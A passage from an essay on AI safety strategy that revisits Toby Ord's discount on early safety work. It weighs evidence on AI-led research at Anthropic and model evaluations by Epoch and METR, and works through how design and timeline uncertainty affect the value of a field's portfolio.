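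The figure does not measure how often Claude decides what to investigate. A laboratory could hand most of its programming and testing to AI while people still chose the architecture. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, warns that if AI moved from collaborating to leading, it would make more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

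There is some evidence of progress towards this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing a new kind of network, but a research programme consists largely of such steps.

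Epoch AI's tests suggest the opposite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks drawn from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

An older group of models showed a similar weakness at improving AI training. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six of them up to $10,000 each to speed up a training task that people had already optimised heavily. METR estimated that one could spend between nothing and $3,300 on each model before human researchers became better value, so most of the models added little. The task was also hard for humans, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

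If AI models that do research mostly recombine published ideas, the parts of the next architecture are more likely to be in print already. That would make it slightly easier to foresee, but outsiders would still have to pick out the right combination, as they would have had to with the transformer in 2016. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents could also try far more combinations at scale, so a successful one might become standard before outsiders had time to study it. Models that reuse ideas in one set of tasks may also still be able to produce new ones.

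AI-led research also weakens some of the evidence that forecasters have relied on. The beliefs of OpenAI's founders were a useful, if imperfect, guide to what the company would build. If models come to choose more of the experiments, their developers' stated plans will be a poorer guide. Secrecy weakens the evidence further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason is understandable, but the redactions leave outsiders to plan with less information than METR had.

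### The rest of Ord's discount

An unknown design was only one of the four reasons behind Ord's nine-tenths loss, and the others remain. In the earlier calculation, each reason multiplied the value of early work by 0.56. Raising the factor for the design to 0.82, as in the table for the 2026 researcher, gives

0.82 × 0.56³ ≈ 0.14

This is an increase of about 46 per cent, but the work still loses most of its value.

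Research done by AI could even strengthen the other reasons for discounting early safety work. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the part used for research done by AI itself. If models can soon do much of the routine work, more of what people do today would have happened anyway. If the discount factor for this fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the total would drop back to 0.10, cancelling the gain from knowing the design.

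Ord also thought it plausible in 2014 that spending an hour on growth, or on pointing people in a better direction, could multiply the hour's value by ten, while spending it on specific research could cut its value to less than a tenth. Better knowledge of the design hardly affects this hundredfold gap. Short timelines affect it much more, because people recruited today need years to become useful.

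They also weaken the whole case for waiting. Each of Ord's factors compares work now with work later, and if transformative AI is three years away, the early end of his range, there is little time left for later work. People would have to use the tools and knowledge of the design they already have, no matter how heavily they would discount the same work under a longer timeline.

In his more recent essay, Ord argues that uncertainty about timelines matters even more for a whole community's portfolio of work than for one person's choices. The same is true of uncertainty about design, because projects that assume the same design will all lose value together if it changes. Suppose every project in the field assumes today's design, with a p of 0.7 and an s of 0.1. The field keeps 0.73 of its value on average, but has a 30 per cent chance of keeping only 0.10. If half the effort went instead to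 projects that kept 0.7 of their value whatever the design, the average would fall only to about 0.72, and the worst case would rise to 0.40.
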